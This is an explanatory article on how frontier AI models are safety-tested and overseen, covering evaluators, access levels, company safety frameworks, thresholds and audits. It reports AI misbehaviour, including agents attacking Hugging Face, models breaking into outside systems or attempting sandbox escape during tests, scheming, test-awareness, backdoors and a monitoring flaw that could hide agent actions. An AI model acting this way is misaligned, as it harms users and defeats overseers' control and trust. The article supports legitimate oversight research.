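# Safety testing and independent oversight of frontier AI development

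## What is tested, by whom, and how the practice began

Safety testing of frontier AI is the attempt to find out, before any harm happens, whether a highly capable AI model could cause serious damage on its own or help someone else do so. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build them, and the companies do most of the testing themselves. Independent oversight is the smaller part, in which outsiders test the same models with their own methods, or check whether the company's tests are sound and its promises kept. KPBS's autumn 2026 report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* estimates that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this. At that time, no law required developers to give any of them access.

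### One model, from training to release

A developer first trains a model on a vast amount of text, then trains it further by rewarding it for completing tasks and behaving as the company wants. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout this process, and a tester with access can examine any of them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of o3, one of its reasoning models, had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

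Staff at AI companies often use a new model in their own work long before the public can. Outside testing mostly skipped this stage, known as internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, external evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. But a model with bad goals may have its best opportunities earlier, inside the company, where it could set itself running without authorisation or tamper with its successor. Apollo Research adds that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, because the attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has a stake in the argument, since it does outside evaluations and wants deeper access, but its point about timing holds regardless.

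Pre-deployment testing comes next, when developers test a model, fix what they find, test again and then decide whether to release it. Most of them report the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model with a system card that did not mention any such tests, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer cannot recall weights once others have copied them, so checks on this kind of model can change little after its release.

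A developer can still patch or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, so testing after release is useful. It is also necessary, because companies keep changing their products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a survey and proposal with more than forty authors, that companies frequently update systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess them. An accurate finding can become misleading within weeks, or even days.

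### What the tests ask

Testers ask what a model can do, what it tends to do, whether its safeguards hold, and whether the company follows its own rules. A reassuring answer to one of these questions does not answer the others.

In a capability test, the tester wants the model's best performance. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, began by asking whether a model could copy itself across the internet. Its researchers looked for the prompts that worked best, gave the model useful tools and trained it further on parts of the task. If the model still came nowhere close to succeeding, they could be fairly confident that the released version would fail too, TIME reported in 2024. Evaluators call this effort elicitation, and the less thorough it is, the less reassuring a weak result is. For the same reason, developers frequently give the US government's testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed,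 according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

Tests of behaviour, or propensity, measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that the developer or user did not intend. In December 2024 it tested six frontier models and found several capable of scheming when strongly nudged to pursue a goal, a result it lists under *Scheming research*. Because of the nudge, this was partly a capability result, showing that the models could scheme but much less about how often they would without it. Another difficulty is that a model may recognise the test and behave better during it.

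Safeguards become important once a model can do something dangerous. They include training the model to refuse, filtering what users send it, and restricting who gets access. Testers check safeguards by acting as attackers and trying to get past them. A capability test and a safeguard test of the same model can both be accurate yet give opposite impressions, because the model without its protections may be able to help with a cyberattack while the public product reliably declines.

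Assessing the company means examining its people and procedures. Large developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, and someone has to check that they follow through. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models, including the reasoning text the models write before acting, and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models are released. This kind of work is fairly new. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments focused on capabilities and increasingly on behaviour, with comparatively little on how companies manage risk.

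### Who does the checking

Each large developer has its own safety testers. Besides them, a watchdog can be any person, body or AI system that is separate from the work it checks and whose job is to find safety failures.

Governments have set up testing institutes, most prominently the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI access to models before release, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

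Specialist research organisations do much of the remaining work. METR is known for measuring how well models act on their own over long tasks, and Apollo Research for testing whether models deceive. Transluce, another non-profit, works on evaluation methods and their governance. In November 2026 OpenAI signed up all three, and the research company Goodfire, to assess its work from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each organisation's role. METR examines alignment (whether a model does as its developer intends) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reward-based training run. Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire studies models during training. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's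 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the access much narrower than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

Commercial firms have also entered the field. Accenture, a consultancy that also does other business with Anthropic, became the company's first embedded evaluation partner in September 2026. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, had earlier agreed to develop tests with the US institute so that developers could test once and share the results with several governments if they wished, according to *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*.

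AI systems now help oversee other AI systems. A monitor reads another model's actions or reasoning and flags suspect cases, while an auditing agent plans and runs tests on another model. These automated overseers also need testing. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

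### From GPT-4 to the institutes

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. One of the testers was ARC Evals, a small team that Beth Barnes had started the year before at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, after leaving OpenAI. The team could not train the model further on specific tasks, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. Both improvements were relevant to the abilities the team was trying to measure. OpenAI conceded in the GPT-4 system card that a reliable judgement would need experiments on the final version.

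Governments took up the idea within months. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order directing NIST, the US standards agency, to write guidelines for testing AI systems. At a summit in Britain that November, the 29 signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, including the US and China, agreed that developers of the most powerful systems are responsible for making them safe through testing and evaluation. Britain and the US founded their AI Safety Institutes around the same time. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily committed to publishing safety frameworks. The tests lagged behind these declarations. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME in early 2024 that "the evals are not ready."

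Both institutes have since changed their names. The British one replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. The American one became CAISI that June, with its main tasks largely unchanged, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Its name changed again in autumn 2026, to the one given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to La Nación's report, by November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

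### Evaluation and audit

ARC Evals became an independent organisation, METR, in December 2023. Some people had begun to describe its early work as auditing. METR publicly objected that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and called the work informal pilots and research collaborations. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to report its findings outside the companies. It had also lacked the access that a proper evaluation requires, and there was no formal expectation that its results would affect a release.

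The distinction matters because a company can truthfully announce that outsiders tested its model when those outsiders could not vouch for it. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation running it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. They define a frontier AI audit as a combination of the two, in which a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. A biology test of a new model, run over a few days through an ordinary user connection, is only an evaluation, however skilled the testers.

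They write that, by this definition, auditing of frontier AI did not yet exist at the end of 2025. They are not quite consistent, since they also count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the people calling for more outside scrutiny would be paid to provide it.

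### Why companies should not only test themselves

A developer's own staff know the model best and can use every checkpoint without asking permission. No sensible proposal would replace them. They can still miss things, as Anthropic acknowledged after it and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. Anthropic wrote that no single research team could explore all the productive ideas for such tests, VentureBeat reported.

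OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI's experts found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. At first they thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an outsider control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI had its own security testing, but finding the problem took a team with a different mix of skills and some persistence.

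The other argument is about incentives, because the company that judges whether a model is safe enough also profits from releasing it. Brundage and colleagues warn of pressure on safety teams to narrow a test or approve it early to meet a launch date. They draw much of their support from other industries, citing the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where regulators had left too much of the certification to the manufacturer. External auditors can have bad incentives too. Enron had one, and Brundage and colleagues use its collapse to illustrate what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue.

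An outside evaluator does not fix a poor test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told the US broadcaster NPR, in a report carried by KPBS, that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. That problem remains whoever runs the test. An outsider does bring different ideas and may have less reason to want a particular result.

Publication by companies cannot fully replace outside review. Some of what a reviewer needs would be dangerous to make public, such as details of how a model might help with a biological weapon or how to defeat a safeguard. Some of it is a legitimate trade secret, and much of it takes an expert to interpret. Publication also lets the company choose what to disclose. A reader of a system card usually cannot tell under what conditions the company ran the tests, or whether it softened an unwelcome result. In DeepSeek's case,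 Transformer could not establish whether the company had skipped safety testing or had merely not reported it.

Brundage and colleagues therefore favour confidential review modelled on financial auditing, in which an independent expert sees the sensitive material and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on. The public then has to trust both the reviewer and the terms on which the reviewer may speak. After examining OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood Research gave the company a 61-page report. They had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact, and they could not independently disclose what it removed.

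## Setting the results that would stop or restrict a release

Even a full, freely published report will not affect a release unless someone has decided beforehand which results would stop it. Developers are supposed to decide this in their safety frameworks.

The reasoning starts with a threat scenario, a plausible way a model could lead to disaster. In one scenario from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), people with no more than an undergraduate science degree use a model to make and deploy a biological weapon. The company bases a capability threshold on this scenario, defined as the ability to "significantly help" such people do it. Nobody can test that ability directly, so evaluators use indirect tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped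 novices, had it attempt parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

Developers need a safety margin because a stand-in can mislead, and because a model can become more capable after the test through better prompting or further training. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a margin that called for a warning while the model was still a sixfold scale-up short of the threshold. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support that much precision.

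Reaching the threshold triggers required safeguards. For the weapons scenario, Anthropic promises filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, exemptions only for trusted users, and protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether these measures are enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create.

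### What the frameworks have in common, and where they differ

METR compared twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the framework. Nine set capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to thorough elicitation of a model's capabilities, which is a serious gap.

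Anthropic has rewritten its policy since then, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. METR examined version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that automates AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have one for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's current table does not, so hacking ability alone, however advanced, would not put a model over any threshold in it. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, and Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems placed where they could sabotage something important.

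The baseline for measuring a model's added risk matters as much as the list of dangers. OpenAI compares a model's help in creating known biological threats with the help available from 2021 tools, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. If a company instead compared each new model with the best one already on the market, every increase in risk would look small, and the total could grow without limit.

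OpenAI requires security controls during development and adequate safeguards before deployment for any model that reaches its High level. If a model reaches Critical, it needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskiest internal ones, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. METR also lists Google DeepMind among the companies that specify when they test.

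Companies differ most in their conditions for halting. OpenAI's are the simplest. It does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, though it alone judges what is sufficient. According to METR, Google DeepMind has conditions for halting both deployment and development. Anthropic now firmly promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. If rivals are close and some are careless, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

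### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's earlier promise was much broader. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The rewrite of 24 February 2026 removed this language.

The old pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, point to a footnote that allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The 2023 version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and the second version widened the exception. Many readers nonetheless took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

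Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Anthropic had expected thresholds to produce clear moments of alarm that would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", passing most of the quick biology tests. The company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness. Some of the protections that future models might need also looked impossible for one company to build. The research institute RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

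The underlying argument is that if one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Williams and Freund find this persuasive. They also accept that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced an expensive halt. They would rather have an honest policy than a pledge the company would break, and they welcome the Risk Reports. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies will weaken their own promises and offer nothing in return, and that Anthropic still judges its own safety work.

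In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) granted that the company had technically reserved the right to change course, but considered its experiment in governing itself to be over. In a follow-up, he called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". METR's Chris Painter, who had reviewed an early draft, told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind capabilities. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) repeated his remarks.

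Competition explains why a company might not want to pause alone, but not why it should also judge its own progress, choose most of its own redactions and face compulsory outside review only in rare cases. Anthropic could have dropped the pledge and still accepted more scrutiny. Williams and Freund suggest, for example, that it could have required board approval before deploying any model above a set capability level.

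### Thresholds that move

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to keep such limits fixed. Until February 2026, its policy had two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. If a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own.

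On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed the lower level and, with it, the obligation to write the case.

The remaining threshold has changed twice since. In the July version, a model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. The July revision also settled a disputed case by specifying that the second test is not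 met if AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall pace of progress stays level because other sources of progress have slowed.

There are innocent explanations for these changes. Anthropic says the onset of runaway self-improvement has proved hard to define, it publishes a log of its changes, and it wrote a report on the sabotage risk of Opus 4.6 even though it had judged that the policy did not require one. But readers cannot tell from the new wording whether a change refines the policy or evades it. It is more useful to check how close the company's best model was to the old threshold when the threshold changed, and the model was close when this happened in February 2026.

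In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level, a set of safeguards for more dangerous models, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without defining the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a later revision. Anthropic said it now defined the capabilities that would require the fourth level, although it had dropped the promised tests for early warning signs. That same month it narrowed the third level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

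### GPT-6 Astra: a threshold that restricted a release

A threshold had a practical effect on how OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. In August 2026 the company was still recovering from its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which it had discovered only about a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It had paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, to isolate its systems better and monitor them more closely. Astra had played no part in the attack.

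On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

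OpenAI acted before it had proof. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and used monitors to read its reasoning wherever it worked as an agent, including in training and tests. Acting on "cannot rule out" gave OpenAI a safety margin, which was better than Anthropic's old multiple of six because it did not depend on a forecast.

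By 1 September OpenAI had its results, which it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks from known flaws. Some of the test material might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on the new version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

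OpenAI decided that this met the threshold. But the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the expert trials OpenAI described concerned one browser and one operating system, so a company could have argued that the threshold had not been met. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, but another company, or OpenAI itself under more pressure, could choose differently under the same policy.

Assessing the safeguards required just as much judgement. Given a set of requests designed to trick the models into providing forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low, so outsiders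 cannot check the results against a pass mark. It also did not say which person or committee decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

OpenAI announced the release in its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards might also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

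After the release, on 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and it added the model's results on the new versions. Anyone reviewing the release decision later needs to know which version of each test the company relied on.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the training delays

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal alignment tests. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

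Restricting features had worked for GPT-6 Astra because much of the danger came from what users might ask for, and a company can choose its users. Such restrictions do little about a model that exceeds its instructions, since it may do so for a trusted customer on a harmless task. OpenAI's framework also has no threshold for this behaviour. METR lists the framework's categories as biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI addresses behaviour only indirectly, by requiring protection against unauthorised actions once a model is dangerous enough. The capability threshold led to a restricted release, but the outright stop came from a kind of result for which the framework set no threshold in advance, and it also depended on researchers who were willing to object.

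Companies have also used their own discretion in pausing training. In the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training, Anthropic after its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. According to Fortune (2026), some in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter that both companies had endorsed. The letter asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. One popular commentator hoped that the next pause would come before a loss of control.

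On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) says the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, which KTVU and Mathur do not mention.

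The six-week delay is some evidence that a company may slow down alone without a binding pledge. Amodei noted that the leading US developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a real sacrifice. But the old pledge might have required a far longer delay, and in the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The company also chose the length of the delay and can choose when it ends.

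### Safety cases

With a threshold, the developer looks for signs of danger and can proceed if it finds none. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It shifts the burden of proof to showing safety, so the developer should not go ahead if the argument fails. The two approaches differ most in what Anthropic calls the zone of ambiguity, where the evidence shows neither safety nor danger.

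Anthropic moved partly in this direction in October 2024, when it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold. Its current recommendations for the industry ask for a "strong argument" at every threshold. For example, an AI system used inside a developer might sabotage its successor's training. While models are weak, the developer can simply argue that the model is incapable of this. As models improve, the developer has to show some combination of other things, such as that no model has enough access to do serious damage, that sabotage would be noticed, that monitors watch what models do, and that the model has no tendency to deceive. Once AI systems do much of the safety research, the developer must also consider that a model may have tampered with the evidence.

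The value of a safety case depends on who can reject it. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and that outside bodies should ideally judge these arguments. For now, it mostly recommends that the industry make such arguments and does not commit to meeting the standard unilaterally.

OpenAI has proposed requiring safety cases before large training runs. The decision would then come when stopping costs less and the model cannot yet do any harm. The safety case would also be harder to write, because the developer would have to predict abilities that nobody has measured. It would probably have to rest more on the security of the training environment than on the model. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it held back a large run for future versions of Astra until new safety and security requirements were in place, and restarted it on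 the 28th.

### Tests that come after the model is in use

Most frameworks were designed around the release date rather than internal deployment. Anthropic's policy now covers some of that earlier period. It requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed in public. The company may make that determination well after its staff start using the model, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline.

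OpenAI's Critical level applies during development, which in principle avoids this gap. But the company had to build Astra before it could learn that the stricter rules applied, and when it found out, some of its internal work with the model did not meet them.

In November Anthropic added a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones, Scripps News reported. Two weeks is not long to test a frontier model, but this rule is easier to verify than most of the thresholds in these frameworks, because anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it had waited.

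## Agreeing access, time and terms with outside evaluators

An outsider can check Anthropic's 14-day wait only if a contract gives access to the company's records. The same contract sets which model the outsider tests, for how long, and what they may publish. Developers usually negotiate these terms separately with each evaluator, and Brundage and colleagues found that the public rarely sees them. This makes a clean result hard to interpret, since the model may have passed only because the evaluator had too little access to find problems.

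### Which model, and how much of it

A developer has checkpoints of a model, the version it plans to release and often a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, however harmful. Results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the finished model. Even the finished model may behave differently in the product, since the company can change its tools, filters and standing instructions without retraining it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors in the more thorough audits to take a statistical signature of the tested model and check it against the model customers are using. Otherwise the auditor has to take the company's word that the two models match.

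An evaluator who has to wait for the public release must work through the product's filters and usage limits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the filters hide what the model could do without them, and that the limits may allow too few runs for reliable statistics. With the helpful-only version, an evaluator can test for the dangerous ability directly. An evaluator who can switch the filters on and off can also see how much they help. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outsiders tested the company's models for cyber and biological dangers both with and without safeguards.

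A wrong answer may mean that the model cannot do the task, that it refused, or that it failed on purpose. The chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, helps evaluators tell which. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test, compared with none of the comparison samples. Without the reasoning text, Apollo Research would have seen only the correct answers, which were reassuring, and missed the model's suspicion.

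Many evaluators have only black-box access, which means they send the model text and read its replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. It also lets evaluators fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data.

The probabilities are useful because a model's answers vary from run to run. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.995 to the power of 100). With the probabilities, the evaluator can often calculate how likely a particular answer is without having to see it. Fine-tuning is useful because training a model to refuse can hide an ability without removing it, and further training may bring the ability back. An evaluator who cannot fine-tune the model can report what prompting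 achieved, but someone who steals the weights might get much more out of the model.

White-box access gives evaluators everything else, including the model's internal states as it runs. This makes it easier to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only particular inputs trigger. Charnock and colleagues write that backdoors are very hard to detect with black-box access alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training dataset. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for these methods came from open models. That may no longer be true, because OpenAI's November contract with Goodfire covers work on model internals.

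### What the company has to explain

Evaluators also need information about the model. If the model refuses a dangerous question, the cause might be a line in its system prompt, and evaluators can rule that out only by reading the prompt. A list of the hazardous topics in the training data helps evaluators decide where to look for dangerous abilities. As of January 2026, no frontier company appeared to have given evaluators more than this kind of basic information about training data.

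Companies can share their own test results in more or less detail. The least they can offer is a bare assurance, such as OpenAI's statement to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is better than nothing, but it does not reveal how OpenAI ran its tests. A description of the methods and sample sizes would let the evaluator judge whether the results were precise. The evaluator needs the full reports and transcripts to see whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the test was poor.

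All of this concerns one model, but the company may have a riskier one that only its staff use and that has broader permissions than the public product. To learn about it, an evaluator needs records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of its decisions and interviews with its staff. Without these, an evaluator cannot draw conclusions about the company as a whole, even if the tested model does well.

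### Time and computing power

Developers give outside evaluators anywhere from no time before release to 20 working days, and a few recent contracts allow more. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and try well-known ways around the safeguards. They usually do not have time to design tests for the specific model, adapt old ones properly, or repeat those that went wrong. A short evaluation can therefore reveal an obvious danger, but it gives little assurance that a subtler one is absent.

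The company may keep changing the model during a long test, so the evaluators may end up studying something quite different from the version on sale. The best remedy is to start earlier and reserve a few days for testing the final version.

The computing budget is easy to overlook. When UK AISI raised the budget for a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A score from the smaller budget would have understated what the model could do. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report such scores as lower bounds. It also recommends stating the expected cost of a success, since an attacker can try again. If an attempt costs $50 and one in 50 works, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford.

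More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to words needs fewer runs, which saves time and money. But a thousand pages of documents are of little use if they arrive only four days before the test ends.

### What the evaluator may publish

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators that show how much control a developer can keep. Evaluators could use their work for non-commercial research, but only if OpenAI approved the publication in writing. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit the company's reasons for refusing. Confidential information includes the terms of the contract and the outputs of any model still unreleased on the proposed publication date.

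Under the more generous terms in another excerpt, confidentiality lapses after two years, except for trade secrets, and evaluators can publish research results obtained from a publicly available version. But an evaluator who found a serious fault in a checkpoint that never reached the public would still generally need permission to publish it during those two years. Readers therefore cannot take an evaluator's silence as a sign that it found nothing. Apollo Research got better terms for its work inside OpenAI in November 2026. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

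### How much access is enough

Charnock and colleagues combine these choices into three Access Levels. At AL1, evaluators have black-box access to several versions of the model, including the helpful-only one. They can see the model's chain of thought and switch off its filters, and they receive basic information and have at least 20 working days. AL2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests. AL3 adds full white-box access and complete internal reports, and gives evaluators more than 20 working days.

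They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for significant jumps in capability. They consider AL2 clearly achievable for frontier companies today. AL3 would suit even larger jumps, particularly when the decision to release depends on the result, as it should for many frontier releases if developers take their own thresholds seriously. The levels are also intended to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the EU's code of practice asks for but doesn't define.

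Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusion and how little that conclusion relies on the company's own statements. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What could still go unnoticed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
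| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; chain of thought; word probabilities; filters that can be switched off; some documents and interviews | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
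| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

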